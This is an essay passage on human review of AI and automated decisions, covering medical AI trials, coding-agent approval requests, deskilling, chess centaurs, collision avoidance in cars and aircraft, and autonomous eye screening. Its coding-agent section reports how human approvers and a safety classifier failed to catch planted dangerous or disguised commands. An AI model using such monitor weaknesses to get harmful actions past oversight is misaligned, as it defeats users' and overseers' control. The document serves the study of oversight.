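A newer trial looked at what doctors leave out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later extended) used real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. In April 2026 the researchers asked 101 American doctors to write a plan for each of six such cases. The doctors could not use AI for two cases, had a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two.

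Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. A plan scored well if it contained the appropriate actions and few inappropriate ones, with more weight on those that could cause or prevent severe harm. The doctors scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than leading models working alone. Many doctors hardly used the AI, and some ignored it. Those who exchanged messages with GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two exchanges per case.

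In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions that the doctor then omitted. If the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did in those conversations. So the recommendations and the doctors' plans each included useful actions that the other lacked.

It is less clear how often the doctors deliberately rejected the advice. A doctor who reads twelve suggestions may write down only eight because the other four seem wrong or obvious, or because time has run out. The scoring software also counted an action as missing unless the doctor wrote it down explicitly. The CORA experiment offers a cleaner measure because its doctors had to give an answer both before and after seeing the advice. In 171 decisions, the doctor's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The doctors switched to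 CORA's answer in 110 of these and kept a wrong one in 61, or 36%.

Wu and colleagues also found that the models they tested made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and that more than 80% of those errors were omissions. Omissions make medical advice hard to check, because a doctor can look up a strange drug or an excessive dose but has to think of a missing blood test unprompted.

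### Accepting bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. The opposite failure is overruling good advice, and the same person can do both. In the CORA study, there were 48 decisions in which the doctors had a correct answer and CORA gave an incorrect one. The doctors switched to CORA's answer in 17 of them and kept their own in the other 31, so they were not simply deferring.

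That 65% overstates the share of errors the check caught, because it leaves out the cases in which the doctor's first answer was also wrong. CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 decisions. In 44 of them the doctor's first answer was wrong too, and none of those doctors ended with the right one. So the doctors finished with a correct answer in 31 of 92 cases, about a third. This is the figure closest to *q*, the share of errors caught in the invoice calculation. It is low partly because doctors gave up correct answers and partly because the same questions were hard for both doctors and the software.

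Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects against bad advice. They had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect of bad advice but did not eliminate it.

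Other experiments found effects in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify for themselves. Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced doctors' accuracy, even though they could choose whether to consult it.

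These studies plant errors more often than good software makes them, so they don't show that AI advice does harm on balance. In the CORA study, where the errors were the system's own, the system corrected 110 wrong answers, while the doctors turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that when eight pathologists examined lung tissue with AI help, 9.1% of readings went from wrong to right, and improvements outnumbered losses. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to stop the remaining errors needs to know how well they do on those errors, which an average score doesn't show.

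### Approving a coding agent's requests

A doctor in a trial sees a handful of cases, while someone supervising a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, may get hundreds of approval requests a day. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file, much like level 5 on the ten-level scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

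Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little about how carefully they looked, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To find out, Anthropic worked through a research company to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced a request with a plainly dangerous command that would not actually run.

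Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. The careless clerk in the invoice calculation caught 20%, and that clerk's check was not the best choice at any error rate.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these numbers, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

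Many users have stopped checking. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some time used a setting that skips approval requests or had clicked "don't ask again" for the kinds of commands that can do the most damage. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

The same users paid much more attention to plans. When Claude Code proposed a plan before starting work, they rejected it 39% of the time. Often the user probably just wanted something different, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. But plans come up rarely and concern the user's own aims, about which the user has information the software lacks. Usually none of this is true of a request to run one more shell command.

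### Losing the skill to step in

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of chemical plants, steelworks and other automated systems. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and those are often the hardest. The operator must usually watch the machine and take over when it fails.

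Even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, according to wartime and post-war vigilance research cited by Bainbridge. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed.

Taking over is harder still, because skill depends on practice. An operator who controls a process by hand makes small, well-timed adjustments and knows how the process will respond. After months of only watching, the same operator makes clumsy, excessive corrections and is slower to recall how the process behaves. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Someone who has been controlling a furnace all morning knows what it has been doing and is likely to do next, but someone responding to an alarm has to work this out first, under pressure.

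Takeovers also happen in unusual conditions, when the person needs more skill than normal operation requires but has spent a long time using less. Bainbridge observed that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by hand, which their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training.

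The paper also describes a difficulty that practice can't solve. If a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, an operator can't verify each decision, only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the operator disagrees with the computer's decision, there is no obvious reason to prefer the operator's judgment. The hotel reviews raised the same problem forty years later.

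Evidence that doctors lose skill in this way is recent and mixed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors who were getting used to it performed without it.

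The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

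The study did not randomise patients between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the study covered three months on either side in a single country, so seasonal changes and differences in which patients came could have contributed to the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have changed a habit, for instance by scanning the screen less actively because they were used to waiting for a marker.

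A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
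|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, this is fairly good evidence against a large loss of skill, though the confidence interval still allows a moderate one. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because they were learning throughout a trial that lasted years, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain why their results differ.

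These studies make a loss of skill in colonoscopy plausible but not yet established. Neither tests Bainbridge's strongest claim, about people who almost never do the task by hand and new staff who never learned it. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on many days. Aviation and other fields with longer experience of automation provide better evidence on that claim.

### Remedies

The most popular proposal is for the software to show its reasons and confidence level, so the reviewer has something to examine. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference across their experiments. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

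The study by Chanda and colleagues had a more worrying result: doctors more often gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited text supported CORA's wrong one. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited text supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no cited text supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. A text about the right disease could look like evidence for the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so part of the gap may exist because some questions made CORA's answer more persuasive regardless of the citations.

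Written reasoning has done better in at least one case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for advice to doctors on radiology cases. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, while a bare answer or a list of possible diagnoses gave no significant improvement over no advice. By contrast, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that 28 doctors improved when they saw a model's candidate diagnoses but did not improve significantly with a further step. Reasons probably help when a doctor can compare each step with the scan or the notes, whereas a highlighted region or a reference mostly makes the answer look better supported.

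Another approach is to ask people only about doubtful cases. This saves their attention, but something else has to decide which cases are doubtful. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many users in August 2026, uses a classifier to check each command and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval of each action.

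The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted for its testers. The testers approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943, so having a person check every command as well would have added almost nothing.

That test used commands that were obvious once somebody looked. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, tried disguised attacks, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after improvements. A user who sees only the blocked commands cannot catch these. Anthropic's figures don't establish that people examine a flagged command more carefully, although the high rejection rate for plans makes this likely.

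The automatic check works best when it makes different mistakes from the system it reviews. Wu and colleagues had language models review one another's medical plans, and review by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than a model's review of its own work. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work, and some combinations of models made the result worse.

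The third proposal is to have the person judge before seeing the software's advice. This preserves independent information that might be lost if the person saw the advice first. The evidence that it improves the final decision is weak. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their opinion first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, but the difference was not significant. All the doctors in the CORA study answered first, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their correct answer about a third of the time.

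Answering first may be more useful if the person doesn't also have to settle the disagreement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and AI models for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined both were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because people and models made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. This gain came from pooling separate judgements, not from a doctor reviewing a recommendation. A hospital that worked this way would draw on its doctors' knowledge but use a formula to choose between conflicting diagnoses. It would still have to decide whether a doctor could overrule the result.

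## What happened in fields where software overtook people

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when AI was better than people at a task, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. Each experiment tested a system once, at a fixed level of ability. Chess, driving, flying and eye screening have records covering years or decades, long enough to see whether people kept taking the last step as the software improved.

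### Chess

Early chess programs advised players as well as playing against them. A player could enter a position and read the program's preferred moves, each with a score. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Programs on ordinary desktop computers decisively beat leading players in 2005 and 2006, and nobody has staged a major match between a person and a machine since.

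Kasparov responded to his defeat by proposing that people and machines play as partners. In June 1998, he played six games against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Before making a move, each player could test it on a chess engine, a program that calculates and scores moves. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the engines may have cancelled out much of his advantage, though six games are too few to be sure.

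Freestyle chess tournaments, which began on the internet in the mid-2000s, allowed any mixture of people and programs. Players called a mixed team a centaur. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters with computers and human helpers had knocked out nearly everyone else in the 2005 event, but a team called ZackS won it. The team was two American amateurs who were good at running chess software. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters, so they contributed mostly by choosing well among the moves their engines suggested.

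In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the American computer scientist Kenneth Regan measured how good the centaurs' moves were. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to analyse 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. The teams played Stockfish's first choice more often, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. But they took slightly fewer than half of the top places when performances were ranked by how little the moves worsened the position on average. Perhaps the teams found the best move more often but made bigger mistakes when they missed it.

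Centaurs still had an edge in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament of 30 players, most of them centaurs. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines playing alone and led 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Twenty of the wins came with White, which moves first. The centaurs scored about 65% with White but only 44% with Black. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from good opening preparation and almost vanished when the opening gained them nothing.

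The people also lost points for their teams. They pressed wrong buttons, misread the analysis and used up time operating the software, whereas an engine alone could keep calculating while its opponent thought. In round nine, Erdogan Günes spent three and a half minutes on a move that several engines scored as leading to a draw. He trusted them and traded into an equal ending, but later analysis showed that he had missed a winning queen check. Stockfish needed about three minutes on a four-core computer to find the check, and Houdini, another leading engine, needed 80 minutes. Günes's opponent had seen the check on his screen because he was running a third engine.

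Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* puts the turning point around 2007, after which wins in mixed chess came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Nickel's figures suggest this is too early for the best teams, which were still beating lone engines seven years later. By 2017 they had lost that lead. The engine Zor won that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third.

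Correspondence chess players may use engines and can spend days on a move, so they have ample opportunity to contribute. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, finished that final with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by finding opening moves whose benefits lay too far ahead for the engines of the time to detect. Newer engines, which use neural networks to judge positions, have removed most of those opportunities.

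Edwards thinks people can still contribute through long-term planning. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he said that the new ideas and long manoeuvres in his recent games were human in origin and that the computer had only checked them. In one game from the final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn. The next stage of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw.

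In the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, 17 players played 136 games. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins were awarded because one player, the former world champion A.S. Dronov, had died, and the ten players who received them now share the title. The organisers could find only 15 qualified players for the following final.

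*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments now end in draws. Organisers are testing a scoring system that gives extra credit to the side with more material at the end of a drawn game. The draws show that almost no player can improve on the engine's moves by enough to win, even with days to think. This doesn't mean people make the play worse, since someone who just copies the engine will also draw.

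Chess engines that work on different principles sometimes disagree, so it can again help to choose which one to follow in a given position. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program, rather than a person, now makes this choice.

In his first conversation with Tallinn, Karnofsky predicted that in any domain a team of people and computers would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone (Karnofsky and Tallinn). In chess, the two milestones came close together, but for well over a decade after Deep Blue's victory, the best engine could beat any person while a good team of people and computers could still beat the engine.

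Chess players still choose their own moves when they play each other, because they want to play the game themselves. In 2026 Magnus Carlsen beat Fabiano Caruana 2.5–1.5 for the world title in a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. This form is also called freestyle, but it bans engine help. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, reports that Caruana lost the decisive game from a winning position and then missed chances to level the match. A modern engine would probably have made neither mistake. Players now use engines mainly to prepare and to learn, and ChessBase sells its program Fritz as a personal trainer.

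### Road vehicles

Collision software in cars has two common forms. Forward collision warning uses a camera or radar to track the vehicle ahead and alerts the driver when a crash is close. Automatic emergency braking gives the same alert, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. At 100 km/h, a car travels 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared cars with these systems to cars of the same models without them. An update to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) reported 27% fewer rear-end crashes with warning alone and 50% fewer with warning and automatic braking. For crashes that injured someone, the reductions were 20% and 56%, respectively.

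Cicchino (2018), in *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking Systems*, found a similar pattern in General Motors cars:

| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with warning alone | Reduction with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 43% |
| With any injury | 30% | 64% |
| With an injury in another vehicle | 32% | 68% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of automatic braking alone. The cars with only a warning used a camera that could detect a vehicle up to 60 metres ahead and worked only above 40 km/h. The cars that braked automatically used radar, sometimes with a camera, which reached about 110 metres and worked at very low speeds. They also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Buyers had also chosen these systems as options, and may have driven differently from other buyers.

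Lorries were an exception, in that automatic braking did no better than warning the driver. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) covers 62 haulage companies and more than two billion miles of driving. Warnings reduced rear-end crashes by 44% and automatic braking reduced them by 41%. IIHS had not expected this and suggested that differences in the drivers or the equipment might explain it. If professional drivers respond to nearly every warning in time, automatic braking can prevent few additional crashes.

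Later cars do at least as well. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) uses data from 98 million vehicles and reports reductions in front-to-rear crashes of up to 52% in newer models.

American regulators now want new cars to brake automatically, not just warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires automatic braking on all new cars and light trucks by 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The vehicles must be able to brake for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph.

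In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The agency said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, and a road safety group objected that the delay would endanger road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Nearly all new cars already have automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must perform. Twenty manufacturers have now completed a voluntary pledge to fit it to almost every vehicle of up to 10,000 pounds (IIHS, 2026, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*).

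Emergency braking reverses the usual human check, because the software steps in only if the person has failed to act. Driverless taxis leave much more to the software. Google had already been trying to connect a car to Google Maps when Karnofsky called doing so neither easy nor tempting. In October 2010 the company had announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take over.

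Karnofsky was right that it would not be easy. Google's project became the company Waymo, which did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until October 2020, in Phoenix, Arizona. But it was certainly tempting. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. The company reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

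Waymo chose the comparison and calculated the figure itself, although it also publishes the underlying crash data. A reduction that large is unlikely to come from the choice of comparison alone. The evidence on deaths is much weaker because fatal crashes are rare. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have produced only one or two. Even a fleet with no deaths at all would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower:

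```
chance of no deaths in n miles at rate r:   e^(-r*n)
e^(-r*n) = 0.05    gives    n = 3.0 / r
r = 1.2 per 100 million miles    gives    n = 250 million miles
```

Waymo still employs people to help its cars, mostly by giving advice. A car that meets a confusing set of traffic cones can send a question to a remote worker, who suggests a path, and the software decides whether to take it. Yudkowsky had described mathematicians helping theorem provers in a similar way. The passenger chooses only the destination. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 NHTSA proposed no longer requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. Without a pedal, a passenger could not take over braking, even in an emergency.

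### Aircraft

Airliners carry collision-avoidance software that still leaves the final manoeuvre to the pilot. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance and height. It estimates the time to collision by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile a second, so a warning 35 seconds before collision must come when they are nearly nine nautical miles apart. No pilot could judge this by eye at night or in cloud.

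TCAS first announces traffic nearby. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The advisory usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The United States required TCAS on larger airliners by the end of 1993, after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986.

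The system's designers assumed that pilots would begin to respond within five seconds. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory published a comparison of this assumption with radar recordings from the Boston area. Only 13% of responses to a "climb" advisory were as prompt and strong as assumed. In 63% of cases the pilots moved the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved the opposite way.

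Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged it no threat. TCAS also gives advisories to aircraft that would have passed each other safely, so the figures don't mean that a quarter of crews steered towards a collision. But the other aircraft's unit calculates its advice on the assumption that both crews will comply, so a pilot who overrules the system, even for a sensible reason, can make the other crew's advice wrong.

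On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided above Überlingen in southern Germany. They had been at the same height on crossing paths. A single controller in Zurich was working at two screens that night, while technicians had part of the radar warning system switched off for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb to the Tupolev's crew and a command to descend to the Boeing's.

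The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the system was saying "climb", but the captain answered that the controller was sending them down. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS advisories, then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew received contradictory instructions from the controller and TCAS, and had about half a minute to choose between them. The German investigators found that the rules for the crew were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's flight manual gave air traffic control priority over TCAS. A Japanese airliner had narrowly avoided a collision in similar circumstances in January 2001, when its pilots followed a controller instead of TCAS.

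Regulators responded by removing most of the pilot's discretion. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, made clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that affect its path. Engineers also improved the software so it can reverse its advice when one aircraft fails to comply.

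TCAS is therefore an advisory system only in the sense that a person moves the controls. Pilots can still refuse the advice if, for example, a climb would stall the aircraft, but they are not supposed to weigh it against their own judgement of the traffic. In 2009 Airbus gave the A380's autopilot the ability to fly the advised manoeuvre, while the pilots monitor it and can disconnect it. Airbus later offered the function on other models.

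The US Air Force equipped the F-16, its most numerous fighter, with software that acts. F-16s had long been able to warn pilots that they were about to hit the ground, but such crashes still accounted for about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. In 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

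An incident over Arizona in 2016 showed the value of software that acts. A trainee F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he could not hear. The aircraft's software pulled it out of the dive, and the trainee woke up during the climb. The Air Force credits the software with saving more than ten pilots.

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so they would have switched off a crash-prevention system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made doing no harm the first priority, not impeding the pilot the second and preventing crashes the third. The system acts only when a capable pilot would already have acted, usually with only a second or two to spare, and the pilot can override it.

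Avoiding terrain and avoiding other aircraft also differ in how much the software must account for other people's decisions. An aircraft can escape a mountain by itself because the mountain stays where the map shows it, but when two airliners converge, the safe move for each depends on what the other does. This dependence makes automation harder to certify, but it also makes unpredictable human responses more dangerous, as the collision at Überlingen showed.

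A study of airline pilots partly supports Bainbridge's claim that people lose skills they seldom use. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots' ability to read instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the skills needed to take over when the automation goes wrong: keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

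### Eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, but treatment works well if a specialist finds the damage early, so doctors recommend regular eye exams. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered the problem in 2018, about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year.

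Earlier software marked suspicious spots on retinal photographs for a specialist to review. In 2016 researchers at Google reported that a neural network could grade such photographs about as well as ophthalmologists. In April 2018 the FDA authorised the IDx-DR system to give a result without a specialist looking at the photographs. It was the first such authorisation for an AI system in any field of medicine.

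A nurse or assistant in an ordinary doctor's surgery photographs each eye twice and sends the images to the software. If the images are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should be tested again in 12 months.

The company tested this arrangement in a trial with 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience of eye imaging and received only a few hours of training. Expert graders at a separate centre in Wisconsin then judged the same patients from wider photographs and detailed retinal scans, without knowing what the software had decided. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy and 621 did not:

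| | Software referred | Software did not refer |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 |

The software found 87.4% of the patients who needed a specialist and correctly cleared 89.5% of those who did not. Both figures passed the minimums the company had agreed with the FDA in advance. A patient who got a negative result still had about a 4% chance of having the disease, and around a quarter of those referred did not need a specialist.

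The trial tested the whole process as it would run in practice, including the inexperienced photographers. This was more useful for this decision than a comparison with doctors, although without that comparison the trial can't show that the software surpassed them. Most trials of diagnostic AI test whether a doctor does better with the software, which leaves open how safe the software would be alone. For many patients the alternative was no examination at all, so software that missed one case in eight could still prevent blindness.

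IDx-DR automates the diagnosis and the decision to refer, but not the treatment. A specialist still examines every patient it refers before treating the eye, but nobody now reviews the negative results until the patient's next test.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, argued that the maker of such a system should be liable for its errors, because the doctor using it may be unable to judge its diagnosis. The company took out malpractice insurance on that basis, and the American Medical Association adopted a similar position. Insurers also needed a way to pay for a diagnosis that no doctor had made, and the United States introduced a billing code for it in 2021.

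Two other companies, Eyenuk and AEYE Health, won US authorisation for comparable systems in 2020 and 2022. Use grew slowly at first. James Zou's group at Stanford University found only about 15,000 insurance claims under the new code by mid-2023, although more than 30 million people in the US have diabetes. Even though the software works alone, a surgery still has to buy a camera, train staff and arrange appointments for the patients it refers.

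Most medical imaging AI still advises. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices passed 1,000 entries in 2025, and about three-quarters of them were for radiology. Typically they measure an organ, mark a suspicious area or move an urgent scan to the front of the queue, and a radiologist writes the report. A chest X-ray can show a broken rib, pneumonia, a tumour or a misplaced tube, so software that excels at finding one of them can't replace the person who looks for all of them. Hospitals also already have radiologists, who are paid for a reading whether or not software helped. Developers also have an easier case to prove for software that advises than for software that acts on its own.

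In a few places, software is starting to act on its results. In 2022 European regulators cleared ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, to issue reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as clearly normal, while radiologists read the rest. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each breast X-ray. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found more cancers. Both systems reduce radiologists' work on the easy cases, where they add least, and leave the final decision on doubtful cases to them.

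### Speed, error, liability and enjoyment

| Task | Who takes the last step | Time to decide | Cost of a mistake | Who is mainly liable | Do people value doing it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess between people | The player | Seconds to hours | A lost game | Nobody | Yes, it is the point |
| Emergency braking | The driver, then the software | A second or two | Injury or death | The driver | No |
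| Driverless taxi | The software | Often under a second | Injury or death | The company | Passengers rarely do |
| Airliner avoiding another aircraft | The pilot, who must comply | 15 to 35 seconds | Hundreds of deaths | The airline or air traffic control | Not for its own sake |
| Fighter avoiding the ground | The pilot, then the software | A second or two | A pilot and an aircraft | The air force | No |
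| Eye screening | The software, up to referral | Days | Late treatment or a wasted visit | The software company | Rarely |

The need for speed explains why software acts without waiting for a person in emergency braking, the F-16 and high-speed trading. It does not explain eye screening, where a specialist could easily look at the photographs the next day. Correspondence chess players have far more time than any pilot and still add almost nothing, because they rarely know anything the engine has missed.

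Engineers had reason to keep a person in charge, because a false alarm from TCAS could injure passengers and a sudden climb could endanger an F-16 pilot. But the pilot's own mistakes are just as deadly. The Air Force gave its software control in the few seconds when a pilot who had done nothing was more likely to be unconscious or disoriented than to have a plan. The danger of a mistake is therefore a reason to give control to the pilot or the software, whichever is less likely to make one at that moment.

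Liability has usually fallen on whoever takes the last step, or on the company whose software takes it. Waymo and Digital Diagnostics accept responsibility for decisions that their software makes alone, while makers of radiology software and driver assistance mostly leave responsibility with the doctor or driver. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company. It is hard to tell how far liability holds automation back, because a company confident enough to let its software act is also more willing to insure it.

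Chess is the only one of these fields where people keep a role because they enjoy the activity, and that role is playing, not deciding which move is best. Many people also enjoy driving, but taxi passengers have already chosen to let someone else drive. Waymo replaced a paid driver, and passengers don't take taxis to watch someone drive.

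## The safety case for advice only, and how advice can still do harm

A person who reviews a modern chess engine's moves adds almost nothing to their quality. But Karnofsky's main reason for leaving the last step to people was safety. He thought a very capable AI would be much less dangerous if it could only report its results, even if nobody ever improved on them.

### Karnofsky's case

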